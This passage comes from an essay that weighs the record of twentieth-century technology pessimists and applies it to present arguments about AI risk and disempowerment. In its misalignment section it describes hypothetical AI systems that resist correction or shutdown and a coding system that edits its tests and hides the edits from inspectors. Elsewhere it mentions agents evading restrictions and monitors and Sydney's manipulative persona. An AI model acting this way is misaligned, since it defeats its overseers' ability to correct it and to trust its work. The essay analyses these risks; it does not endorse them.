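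Adorno went further and rejected all forecasting. "Prognosis as such implies manipulation", he wrote, because it treats people as objects whose behaviour an observer can calculate, and "History is not an equation". He was right about forecasts like Spengler's, which left people no alternative. But a demographer can expect a country's birth rate to fall while accepting that couples may decide to have more children, and a government that dislikes the forecast can offer them help. Adorno makes a better point when he cites the historian James Shotwell, who argued that earlier civilisations had rested on the exploitation of people who got nothing from them, and that a society that ended the exploitation need not share their fate. This turns Spengler's prophecy into a conditional forecast, which people can act on.

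### How other forecasters did

The critics' predictions look less poor when compared with those of other people who wrote about the long-term future. In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they thought likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel of experts assess the list, and they judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, so those in other fields were right much less often.

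Other people scored Kahn and Wiener's predictions, which makes the results more credible. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for his optimism about computers, reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and rated 86 per cent correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, judged only about two-fifths of a similar set true or nearly true. Defenders of Spengler and Heidegger who score their own author face the same temptation to be generous.

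Pessimists outside philosophy have had notable failures. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrongly predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. In 1980 he bet the economist Julian Simon that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would rise over the next ten years. All five fell, and people often cite the bet as proof that pessimists are wrong. But economists later found that Ehrlich would have won in most ten-year periods since 1900, so the bet, like any single prediction, is weak evidence about pessimists in general.

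The political psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 82,000 forecasts from 284 experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the experts did little better than chance. Those who explained everything by one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and they did especially badly with long-range forecasts in their own field. Spengler's life cycle of cultures and Ellul's technique are big ideas of this kind, and so are free markets and scientific progress when someone uses them to explain everything.

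If each partly correct forecast in the table counts as half, the critics score two and a half out of eight. That is lower than the futurists' results, but eight forecasts are too few to show a real difference. A forecaster with a 50% chance of being right on each forecast would get three or fewer out of eight more than a third of the time. The critics also chose harder subjects. Kahn and Wiener mostly predicted devices, while Spengler and Ellul predicted how governments and populations would behave.

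### When people come to like what the critics feared

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warned that writing would make people forgetful. The king had a point, since few readers today could recite a long poem from memory, but hardly anyone would give up writing to regain that ability. Anyone judging his prediction has to decide whether it was right because the change happened or wrong because people are glad of it.

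Spengler's one clear success was predicting that industry would spread to Asia. He considered this a disaster because it would end the privileges of white nations. Over the four decades after 1978, nearly 800 million people in China rose out of extreme poverty, and industry was one of the main reasons. By almost anyone's standards today, Spengler was wrong to consider the change a disaster. Whether a prediction came true and whether the predicted change was bad are separate questions, and many arguments about whether the pessimists were right go wrong by confusing them.

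Heidegger's case is less clear. He complained in 1955 that radio, television, films and picture magazines were already closer to people than the fields around their farms. He was right about the trend, but the people affected are divided about whether they mind. In surveys that Pew conducted in 2023, nearly half of American teenagers said they were online almost constantly. When asked about their phones, 51 per cent thought they spent about the right amount of time on them, and 38 per cent thought they spent too much.

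Critics reply that the contented half may approve of their lives because they have never lived otherwise and technological change has shaped what they want. Ellul titled part of his account of how people stop feeling the discomfort that technique causes "Technical Anesthesia". This can happen, and many people in the past accepted conditions that later generations found intolerable. But if a critic explains away every contented person, as Borgmann did, no amount of contentment can count as evidence against the critic's view.

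People who have lived both with and without a technology can help us judge its value. In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and his colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. Those who left reported slightly greater well-being than those who stayed, though they knew less about the news, and they used Facebook about a fifth less afterward. They had valued it less than their earlier habits suggested, which supports a pessimist. Most of them nevertheless went back, as an optimist can fairly point out. For slower changes, such as the loss of village life, researchers can compare people who moved to the city as adults with relatives who stayed. No one can make such comparisons for a change that took three centuries, so the question of its value has to remain open.

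### Heidegger's refusal to prophesy

Some of Heidegger's readers think he should not be judged as a forecaster, because he was describing how things appear to people and not what would happen next. In his lecture "The Turning", he criticized the forecasters of his time, dismissing attempts to reckon up the present in terms of decline, fate and catastrophe as "merely technological behavior". He thought the people who made them collected symptoms as others collect stock. He described this reckoning with the word "morphologically", which points to Spengler, who called his own method the morphology of history. Adorno, who agreed with Heidegger about very little, also objected to this kind of reckoning.

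In his 1955 speech, Heidegger said, "No one can foresee the radical changes to come", but in the next sentence he predicted that technical advance would move faster and faster and never stop. Despite the warning before it, this is an ordinary prediction about the world.

The disclaimer protects his central claim. When he said that calculation "may someday" become the only accepted way of thinking, he was naming a danger, and a danger can be real even if it never comes about. But by the same reasoning, admirers should not credit him with successful predictions. A reader who praises his remark about cybernetics as a prophecy of the computer age has to treat his remark about atomic energy as a prophecy too.

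### How much the record should count

The record should lower a reader's trust in Spengler more than in the other pessimists. His theory that cultures age and die led him to predict that talent would be exhausted and workers ruined, and he was wrong about both. His success with the Weimar constitution owed more to close observation of party politics, which didn't require the theory. He was an unusually sharp observer of the politics of the 1920s but a poor guide to anything beyond them.

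Ellul's predictions were somewhat more accurate. He was right that states would gather far more information about their citizens and that opinions would harden, but wrong that nobody could restrain the state or its methods. His critics would have predicted roughly this from his theory, in which he describes the pressures well but underrates the people who resist them. His scepticism about the golden age scientists predicted is a reason to listen to him when experts promise a transformed society by a given date.

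Heidegger made too few checkable predictions for them to count much for or against his philosophy. His worst mistake, about nuclear power, has no bearing on whether people see rivers as stores of energy, and nobody can check the forecasts closest to his philosophy. Readers who find his account of enframing convincing will have to use evidence about the present to defend it as a description.

The optimists of the same period were no more reliable than the critics. The predictions *L'Express* published in 1960 about food, famine, population and the moon were wrong, and Heidegger's own mistake was to believe the promoters of atomic power. The pessimists' failures are therefore a reason to discount confident forecasts about whole societies, including hopeful ones, rather than a reason to expect things to go well. They are also a reason to ask forecasters for dates and numbers, which some AI researchers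 now provide.

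## Whether the charges apply to AI risk arguments

AI researchers who warn that people could lose control of their future mostly use one of two arguments. In the misalignment argument, companies build capable systems that pursue the wrong aims. In the gradual disempowerment argument, every system may do what its users ask, but governments and businesses stop needing people. Opponents have made the old charges against both arguments, often without distinguishing between them.

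### The misalignment argument

1. AI companies are building systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and these systems may come to outperform people at nearly all mental work.
2. Developers train them by rewarding behaviour that scores well on some signal, and the signal is an imperfect measure of what the developers want.
3. Training can therefore produce a system with aims that nobody intended, and its developers may not notice.
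4. A system can achieve almost any aim better if nobody corrects it or switches it off, so a capable system may resist correction.
5. A system that outperforms people could resist successfully.

The conclusion is that companies risk a permanent loss of human control if they build such systems before they can train and check them reliably.

Suppose a company rewards a programming system whenever its code passes a set of tests. The system may learn to write good code, but it may also learn to edit the tests, which earns the same reward. If an inspector would undo the edits, hiding them earns more reward than leaving them visible.

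The argument does not require the system to be conscious. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and human extinction and found that many define dangerous AI by sentience or self-awareness. One paper stipulates that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil rightly call such claims speculative, but a system can edit its tests without fearing death. Their sample also came from a September 2024 search of two academic databases, and they acknowledge that blogs and books dominate the debate.

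### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of control that needs no rebellious machine. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI can replace people in nearly all these roles, and competition pushes companies and governments to replace them.
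3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them, and votes and purchases lose much of their force.
4. Some institutions already reward harmful behaviour, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Economy, culture and state influence one another, so people who lose power in one tend to lose it in the others.

The conclusion is that people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events.

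The gradual disempowerment argument is much closer to Ellul than the misalignment argument is. He too described a civilization that nobody planned, in which officials and managers make sensible decisions that together produce a result nobody wants. A better training method could remove the danger of misalignment, but Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could happen even if every developer had one.

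The AI risk arguments improve on Ellul's by explaining what keeps institutions responsive now. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending and workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, so most of the economy consists of people producing things for other people. A state that depends on taxes needs productive citizens. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who may refuse an order. Ellul expected the police to end up supervising everyone, and underrated the courts and parliaments that later limited surveillance. On this account, those limits hold partly because governments still depend on the people they watch, and would weaken if machines did the watching and the fighting.

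Kulveit and colleagues support the point with "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and tend to answer less to their citizens. Taxes on AI companies could have the same effect. Norway is a difficult case for this argument because it has been rich in oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy. They could reply that Norway was democratic before it found oil and still needs its citizens' work and taxes. If so, the comparison suggests that old institutions can survive when a state depends less on its citizens, but not what would happen if it stopped depending on them entirely.

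Kulveit and colleagues also explain how remedies can backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to people without work, those people can buy food, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. Ellul often claimed that technical solutions create new problems, but he seldom identified who gains power and who loses it, as Kulveit and colleagues do.

"Gradual Disempowerment" also largely avoids the complaint that Ellul treated technique as a person. Like Dafoe's account of competition, it attributes the pressure to adopt AI to companies that fear losing customers and governments that fear stronger neighbours. But it offers almost as few remedies as Ellul did. It proposes measuring human influence, limiting AI's influence and strengthening democratic control, but admits that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing humans from losing influence.

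### The eugenics genealogy

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Gebru and the philosopher Torres, takes its name from an acronym for seven outlooks. These include transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings through technology, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that the wish to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities, is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They add that racist and ableist attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

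Some of the history supports these charges. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In 2023 Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* spread the misalignment argument, apologised for a racist email he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in the 1990s. These facts are a good reason to look closely at what such writers mean by a better humanity.

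The origins of the two arguments count against them only if the arguments rest on a tainted premise or on someone's word, or if their holders would believe them whatever the facts. Neither argument has a premise about heredity or the worth of any group. The misalignment argument also has other sources. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that it has the purpose they really want. Kulveit and colleagues take much of their account of the state from political scientists and historians.

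A version of the genealogical charge does apply to the value some writers place on the future. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, object to multiplying a small chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people. The result outweighs any present injustice, so the calculation looks neutral but assumes that rights may be traded for larger benefits, which some people reject. This criticism is fair, but a warning about AI need not count future people. A 1 per cent chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Loi and colleagues would still ask where the 1 per cent came from, since surveys of researchers collect personal judgements about something that has never happened.

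Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, defends transhumanism against another critic, the science journalist Adam Becker. He accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligent AI a fantasy while demanding regulation to prevent it. Becker can reply that companies chasing a fantasy can still waste electricity and gather power. Ćirković is more relevant to the genealogy as evidence that people can accept one part of the supposed bundle and reject another. He is a transhumanist who defends the study of extinction risks, yet he dismisses the fear that advanced AI will exterminate humanity as unsupported.

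Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers give up AGI and work on well-defined tasks whose safety they can check. Some of the people they criticise take a similar position, though the two groups disagree about why companies should stop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has warned about misalignment for many years, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues there propose that the United States and China lead an international halt to dangerous AI development.

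### AlgorithmWatch's charge of determinism

Loi and colleagues also accuse many AI forecasters of technological determinism. In their view, these forecasters assume that technology always advances, and so treat AGI as a fixed point to which policy must adapt. People then ask how to align a superintelligence with human values instead of asking what kinds of AI they want and who should build them.

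The charge of determinism fits some of its targets better than others. Loi and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that his company knew how to build AGI. Altman was selling a product, and his confidence made alternatives hard to see. They also give a 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about misalignment, as an example of pessimistic determinism. But Yudkowsky demands in its title that people shut AI development down, which he would have no reason to do if he thought that technology obeys only its own laws.

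Loi and colleagues call the assumption that AGI is coming speculative, but rapid progress since they wrote has made it much less speculative. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies said their employers believed they could be close to automating AI research. The employees did not treat this as inevitable, since they asked the American government to support international tools for slowing it.

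Other warnings treat the arrival of powerful AI as inevitable but its outcome as open. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until 2040. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, calls the coming period an "inevitable" rite of passage in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), but rejects the belief in inevitable doom as false and self-fulfilling. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he denies that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds, because the size of the danger depends on what developers and governments do.

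Amodei therefore doesn't think that the outcome is fixed or that action is useless, so he isn't a fatalist in most senses of the word. But he also calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build it first. His view of what is feasible deserves some suspicion, because his company's decisions help determine what is feasible. Karpf (2026) answers in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, and that technologies follow money unless regulation changes the incentives.

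In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) charges the gradual disempowerment argument with determinism. He finds that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes people weaker but hardly any that would slow the process. They also expect much the same outcome everywhere, although Europe, China and the United States regulate AI differently. He thinks that people who lose work or independence will organise, as the Luddites did and as Hollywood writers did in their 2023 strike.

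The omission is real, but his examples also show why resistance might fail. The British government crushed the Luddites, and mechanised weaving spread. The writers won limits on the use of AI after a 148-day strike, largely because the studios could not make new scripts without them. If AI could write the scripts, a strike would cost the studios little. Kulveit and colleagues need to show that people will lose this leverage before they use it to protect themselves, but the mechanisms they describe don't establish which will happen first.

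### Restraint in 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. He added that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

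He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones, and committed Anthropic to an experimental wait of 14 days. The AI Futures Project has a mathematical model of how quickly AI could speed up its own development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses it to estimate what these measures would achieve. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same model to estimate how much a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence.

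| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait, applied throughout | Fully automated AI research arrives about 2 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60–90 days) | Fully automated AI research arrives about 2 months later | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |

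Six weeks shrink to two or three days because Anthropic's researchers keep experimenting with the models they already have. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. The estimates in the two columns are not independent, because a mistake in the model would affect both. Even so, they estimate the effect of an act of restraint, which is a kind of evidence that Ellul's debate with his critics lacked. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might add a year or two, and a 60-day wait would add about a third of a year.

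Anthropic's delay contradicts Ellul's law that people necessarily use every technique as soon as it is available, but it fits the weaker claim that competition keeps restraint short. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar complaint about earlier, temporary slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable pacing that others can verify, instead of "ad hoc decisions". Executives who delay a model voluntarily can change their minds, which is why Karpf asks who should set the pace. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its head called for a slowdown.

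Voters applied a different kind of restraint on 3 November, when towns and counties in ten American states decided 41 ballot measures on data centres, which house the computers that run AI. According to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, opponents of data centres won almost everywhere. They mostly objected to electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so the results are weak evidence about fear of misalignment, but they do support Jedlička's expectation of resistance. The votes may have little effect on AI as a whole, because a company that loses a vote in one town can build in another, much as Austria kept its nuclear plant closed without stopping nuclear power elsewhere.

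### Which premises can be tested

Bareis and colleagues say that nobody can prove or disprove futures in which AI escapes control. This is true of undated stories about the end of the world, but several of their premises concern systems that already exist.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat began in early 2023 to present itself to some users as a character called Sydney, which was volatile and sometimes manipulative or hostile. Users posted their conversations with Sydney and journalists wrote about it, so the character entered the text that companies used to train later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies.

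Sydney supports the premise that training can produce behaviour developers did not intend, but it is not evidence that systems resist correction. A chatbot can be hostile to a user without having any aim of its own to protect, and companies now usually modify the models they offer to the public so that the character does not appear.

The premise that a system could defeat people determined to stop it is harder to test safely. A comment published with *Pacing the Frontier* reports that AI agents can now find and exploit weaknesses in real software. A system would probably need such skills to resist its developers, but they would not guarantee success.

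Evidence could also count against the earlier premises. If more capable systems took fewer unintended actions in tests of equal difficulty, that would weaken the case that imperfect training becomes more dangerous with capability. Researchers can also train a model to have a secret aim and see whether colleagues who haven't been told the aim can find it. The misalignment argument is therefore much less vague than Heidegger's claim that people are losing every other way of seeing a river.

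We would learn almost nothing about gradual disempowerment from such tests, because it could proceed while every machine behaved perfectly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest other evidence, such as the share of output that AI produces, the proportion of major business decisions that AI makes, and how much popular culture people still create. These can be measured, but the conclusion is harder to test. In one version of their scenario, people grow richer while they lose influence, and prosperity hides the loss. A sceptic may suspect that Kulveit and colleagues could explain away any amount of good news, as Borgmann did when people told him they were happy. To answer that suspicion, they would have to say in advance how much influence people must lose, and over what, before delegating work to machines counts as disempowerment.

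### Scoring a three-year warning

A researcher might warn of a high risk that AI systems will take over within three years. Her warning has a date, which makes it easier to test than most of Spengler's and Heidegger's predictions, but it has no probability. Without one, readers can't tell how much to lower their confidence in her if no takeover happens. Suppose that "high risk" means 30 per cent, that a sceptic puts the risk at 1 per cent, and that a reader thinks the two are equally likely to be right. If the three years pass without a takeover, the reader's confidence in the researcher should fall only from 50 to about 41 per cent (0.7 ÷ 1.69), because she also thought this outcome was more likely. If she meant 80 per cent, it should fall to about 17 per cent (0.2 ÷ 1.19).

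A judge would also need a definition of "takeover", such as AI systems controlling computers or governments that people have tried and failed to take back. The forecast needs a condition too, because people may act on it and change the outcome. Robert Merton, who wrote the foreword to Ellul's book, coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for cases like a rumour that ruins a sound bank because its customers withdraw their money. A warning about AI can have the opposite effect, since governments that believe it may prevent what it predicts. The researcher could say what risk she expects if companies continue as they are and if they slow down.

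Waiting three years is a poor way to settle the question, particularly if she is right. She and the sceptic could instead make forecasts about nearer-term events on which they disagree, such as how many times in the next year developers will catch a system hiding its actions from its monitors. The results of many such forecasts would be better evidence of their judgement than the result of the single large one.

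Kulveit and colleagues give no date for gradual disempowerment. In their simplified economic model, wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete, so several years of rising wages would not refute their argument. The argument would be much weaker if machines did most paid work for a generation and ordinary people kept their incomes, their rights and the power to dismiss their governments.

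### People who warn about AI and want it

The charge of nostalgia mostly does not apply. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* think that AI could help create a far better future. Even Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, would let people keep the AI applications that are already safe. None of these writers contrasts AI with an older, better way of life.

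Gradual disempowerment is a little more exposed to these charges because it uses present institutions as its standard. Kulveit and colleagues call these institutions "fairly aligned" with human wishes, although they acknowledge that societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. The history of slavery tests their account, in which institutions serve people because they depend on them. American plantation owners depended completely on the labour of the people they enslaved, and responded to that dependence with violence. Being needed protects people only if they are free to withhold what others need. The argument survives this correction, but it then implies that many people today have little to lose because they never had much leverage.

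People who warn about AI but also want it risk repeating Heidegger's mistake of believing the promoters of atomic power. Many people who warn about misalignment expect very rapid progress, as the AI companies do. If the companies are wrong about how soon AI will cure most diseases, people who fear an early takeover may be wrong about its timing for the same reason.

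## What AI writers gain and lose by borrowing from Heidegger and Ellul

Most people who warn about AI developed their arguments without drawing on Heidegger or Ellul. A smaller group starts from the older critics, and most of them conclude that people who fear a rebellious machine are looking for the danger in the wrong place.

### Heystee: technology is already out of control

Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, answers Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation that warns of catastrophe from AI. The argument has five steps:

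1. Technology is out of control when it works against human purposes and people have no obvious way to bring it back under them.
2. Until the late eighteenth century, techniques were few, local and slow to change, so communities could fit them into the life they wanted.
3. Modern societies choose methods for their efficiency in every field, and solve the problems each method causes with another method.
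4. Schools and employers train people to want what efficient methods provide, so few people are in a position to object.
5. Technology is therefore already out of control, and Bostrom's warning comes late.

Heystee would not call technology "rogue", because people are drawn into technique rather than frustrated by it, as they would be by a rogue machine. Technique isn't a particular machine, so no one can confine it or switch it off the way Bostrom hopes to with a dangerous AI. Heystee tries to describe people performing technical operations, to avoid Ellul's habit of writing about technique as if it were a person. On this account, companies developed language-processing software because earlier techniques had produced more data than anyone could read.

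The steps don't quite reach the conclusion. To meet the definition in step 1, technology has to work against people's purposes, but the later steps mainly show that nobody chose its direction. Nobody chose the direction of the English language either, and it serves its speakers well. Heystee would have to name the interests that efficiency damages and explain how to recognise them in people whose wishes it has shaped.

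The evidence that developers can't pick the good techniques and leave the bad is also weak. Heystee repeats Ellul's claim that the bomb had to come before nuclear energy. But Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before the first bomb, and reactors made the plutonium for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Nuclear electricity came after the bomb largely because governments at war had paid for weapons first.

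Heystee ends by accepting that a rogue superintelligence would threaten humanity's existence, and defers to experts on how likely one is. The present loss of control is therefore a second problem alongside Bostrom's, and we still need to know how likely a rogue superintelligence is.

### Thomson: the danger is in how people understand themselves

In *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025), Thomson takes the warnings about AI less seriously. He finds most of the steps between today's systems and a global catastrophe "hazy and amorphous", and thinks the scenarios borrow heavily from films such as *The Terminator*. The only factual basis he could find for them was that language models had shown abilities nobody planned, such as writing computer code. AI companies have since reported agents that got round restrictions to finish their tasks, so his account of the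 evidence is out of date.

Thomson's own argument starts from the belief that intelligence is a single quantity that grows with the number and speed of connections in a brain or a computer. People who believe this expect a machine to be more intelligent than they are. They come to regard their own thinking as slow calculation and overlook practical wisdom. They also look for a quick technical fix whenever a technology alarms them. He attributes this to the same habit of mind, which produces a new symptom after each fix removes one.

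Thomson illustrates the risk with an experiment on himself. He asked ChatGPT to imagine a dystopia and thought the result might do as a first outline for a film, but a successful Hollywood writer called it a mishmash of clichés. When Thomson asked about subjects he knew well, he often found the answers superficial or false. He fears that people will settle for machines that do better than the worst human beings and much worse than the best. He was using GPT-4, and newer models are much better, so the poor quality of its answers is no longer good evidence. But people will still find it hard to judge work in fields they don't know, and fewer people will be able to judge the systems as they improve.

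A machine may be able to defeat people even if they misunderstand intelligence. Thomson reports that no grandmaster can now beat the best chess programs, and those programs don't care about winning. He also denies that Heidegger gives anyone an excuse for inaction. In a note he compares the problem to medicine, where the symptoms may kill the patient while doctors are still looking for the cause, and he admits that Heidegger says too little about this. When a danger could kill everyone, treating the symptoms therefore has to come first.

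### Hecker: studying extinction as technological behaviour

The study of existential risk, which Bostrom founded in the early 2000s, concerns dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In the Cambridge doctoral thesis *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, Hecker (2018) asks what Heidegger would have made of this field. Heidegger thought that trying to master technology only extends it, because people answer each new danger by bringing more of the world under calculation.

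Hecker finds this pattern throughout the field. Researchers call biotechnology and AI "dual-use", meaning that people can use them well or badly. They also treat natural disasters as failures of technology. The physicist David Deutsch, for example, says that people must once have died of cold on top of the materials for a fire, and blames their ignorance more than the weather. By this reasoning, an asteroid would kill people because they hadn't built anything to deflect it. Hecker calls this outlook "technological behaviour", the phrase Heidegger used to dismiss forecasters.

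The label is a criticism only for someone who already thinks that mastering nature is harmful, and Hecker is careful about this point. The researchers want humanity to survive, which takes no utopian ambition, whereas Heidegger hardly seems to have cared. He said that "an uncanny change in the world" would come upon people precisely if the hydrogen bombs did not explode. Yet people would have to survive to recover the kind of thinking he valued. Hecker suggests, as one explanation, that Heidegger believed nothing practical could be done.

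The two sides come closest over AI. Bostrom imagines a system whose only aim is to make paperclips and which turns everything, including people, into material for them. Hecker thinks no example could better illustrate Heidegger's fear of a way of thinking that treats the whole world as stock. The engineers' problem is also partly philosophical, because a system has to know which arrangements of atoms are human beings before anyone can teach it to value them. That looked like a deep obstacle in 2018, but language models now learn the ordinary concept of a human being from the text people write, and the harder question is whether they will act on it.

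### Azaïs: the machine revolt as a distraction

Azaïs argues in *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics* that the dream of an intelligent machine is what unites technologies as different as a route planner, a chatbot, a program that detects skin cancer and an autonomous weapon. To pursue it, engineers treat thinking as calculation, and organisations break work down into tasks that a computer can handle. Workers adapt, so AI makes them behave like machines more than it replaces them. Stories of machines revolting then move the loss of control into an imaginary future, where nobody can do anything about it. Azaïs draws on Ellul, who thought that frightening films made actual technology look reassuring by comparison.

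This is partly a claim about psychology, and researchers have tested something close to it. In experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people. Those who read about catastrophe worried more about it, but no less about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Reading a few headlines is different from growing up with robot films, and the researchers didn't ask about people becoming machine-like. Azaïs could still be right, but he would need other evidence.

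Azaïs also calls the effort to align AI systems a contradiction, because engineers want tools too powerful to understand and also want to master them. That is difficult but not contradictory. Someone who knows no law can control a brilliant lawyer by setting the goal, getting a second opinion and dismissing her if necessary. Alignment researchers are looking for equivalents of the second opinion and the dismissal, and they may fail. Azaïs thinks the one real choice is whether to treat technology as sacred. He rejects doing so, but leaves open what the alternative would involve.

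### Kingsnorth, Goedecke and the charge of reaction

Paul Kingsnorth's *Against the Machine* (2025) is the popular version of the older critique and the one most often called reactionary. Kingsnorth is an English novelist and former environmental campaigner who lives in rural Ireland and has joined the Orthodox Church. Drawing on Spengler, Ellul and Mumford, he argues that a culture depends on its past, people, place and prayer. He calls money, state power and technology together the Machine, and says they wear these foundations away and replace them with science, the self, sex and the screen. He thinks AI carries the process further, and he takes seriously the idea that its builders are calling up a spiritual power. He urges readers to strictly limit the devices they use or, if they can, give them up.

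Kingsnorth accepts the word "reactionary" for his own kind of radicalism, and in a 2017 essay he wondered what a benevolent green nationalism would sound like. His claims need to be judged separately. Researchers can check what screens do to families and neighbourhoods. His claim about a spiritual power will persuade only readers who share his faith or something like it. His use of the word "people" raises the question of who belongs, but a critic of AI doesn't need his answer. A parent can object to a chatbot bringing up her child without believing that a culture needs a single people with a shared past.

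Goedecke, in *Anti-AI nostalgia and the cult of the past*, finds reactionary thinking among programmers. He opens with a parody of a programmer who mourns the days of real hackers and calls AI users degenerate, and compares it with similar lines by Hitler and the fascist writers Julius Evola and Ezra Pound. He notes that the Italian novelist Umberto Eco put the cult of tradition and the rejection of modernism first among the features of fascism. He also criticizes the Luddites, whom many opponents of AI admire, quoting a threatening letter in which they abuse the women in a workshop and tell the owners to hire men again. He fears that people who think they are fighting absolute evil will come to believe that anything is permitted.

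A defender can start with Goedecke's own admissions that a resemblance to fascist arguments refutes nothing and that fascism also had a strong current of enthusiasm for technology. He is less fair when he compares the complaint that AI can't reason and yet will transform the labour market to Eco's remark that fascists describe their enemy as both too strong and too weak. Both parts of the complaint could be true, because a worse product can still win on price. Nottinghamshire knitters who broke frames in 1811, for example, were angry about cheap stockings that fell apart at the seams.

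The programmers' complaint also doesn't have to rest on a comparison with the past. A company could give the same job to two teams, one using AI heavily and one sparingly, and check a year later which team can still find faults in its own code. If the team that used AI heavily can't, it has lost a skill.

The question of who gains from a change is harder to answer. Goedecke describes blind people who now use AI to build the accessibility software they need. Anyone who judges AI only by its effect on expert programmers leaves these users out, much as Heidegger left out the farmhands and Borgmann left out the mother who lit the stove.

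### An office that hands over its judgements

The older ideas are more useful in some cases than in others. Suppose a city's housing office receives 10,000 applications a year for emergency housing. Caseworkers used to decide them. Now an AI system does, applying the city's rules faster and more consistently, and the caseworkers check its decisions. The system works as everyone intended.

| Frame | What stands out | What would count against it | What to do |
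|---|---|---|---|
| Enframing | Applicants and staff have become items to process | Applicants feel better understood than before; staff still raise needs that the system has no category for | Keep a hearing where applicants can talk to a person who has time to listen |
| Technique | Once the system proved faster, nobody considered refusing it, and other cities follow | Cities measure the gain, turn it down and carry on | Decide beforehand which judgements speed should not settle |
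| Misalignment | Very little, unless the system has an aim other than the city's | Decisions change only when relevant facts change | Test the system with altered applications; keep the power to switch it off |

The advice in the first two rows is more definite than Heidegger's or Ellul's. Heidegger's releasement would require only that the office remain able to let go of the system, and Ellul offered awareness but no remedy.

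Ellul and Dafoe also make different predictions about the office. Dafoe attributes technological change to rivalry, and because cities seldom destroy one another, he can expect some of them to decline the system. Ellul's law that people use every available technique implies that all of them will adopt it. If a third of cities still had not adopted it after ten years, Ellul would be wrong and Dafoe would not.

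Tests for misalignment would catch some things a casual observer misses. Thomson mentions a hiring program that added points for "baseball" and subtracted them for "softball", because a company had trained it on records from its own male-dominated culture. Changing that one word in an application and comparing the scores would expose this.

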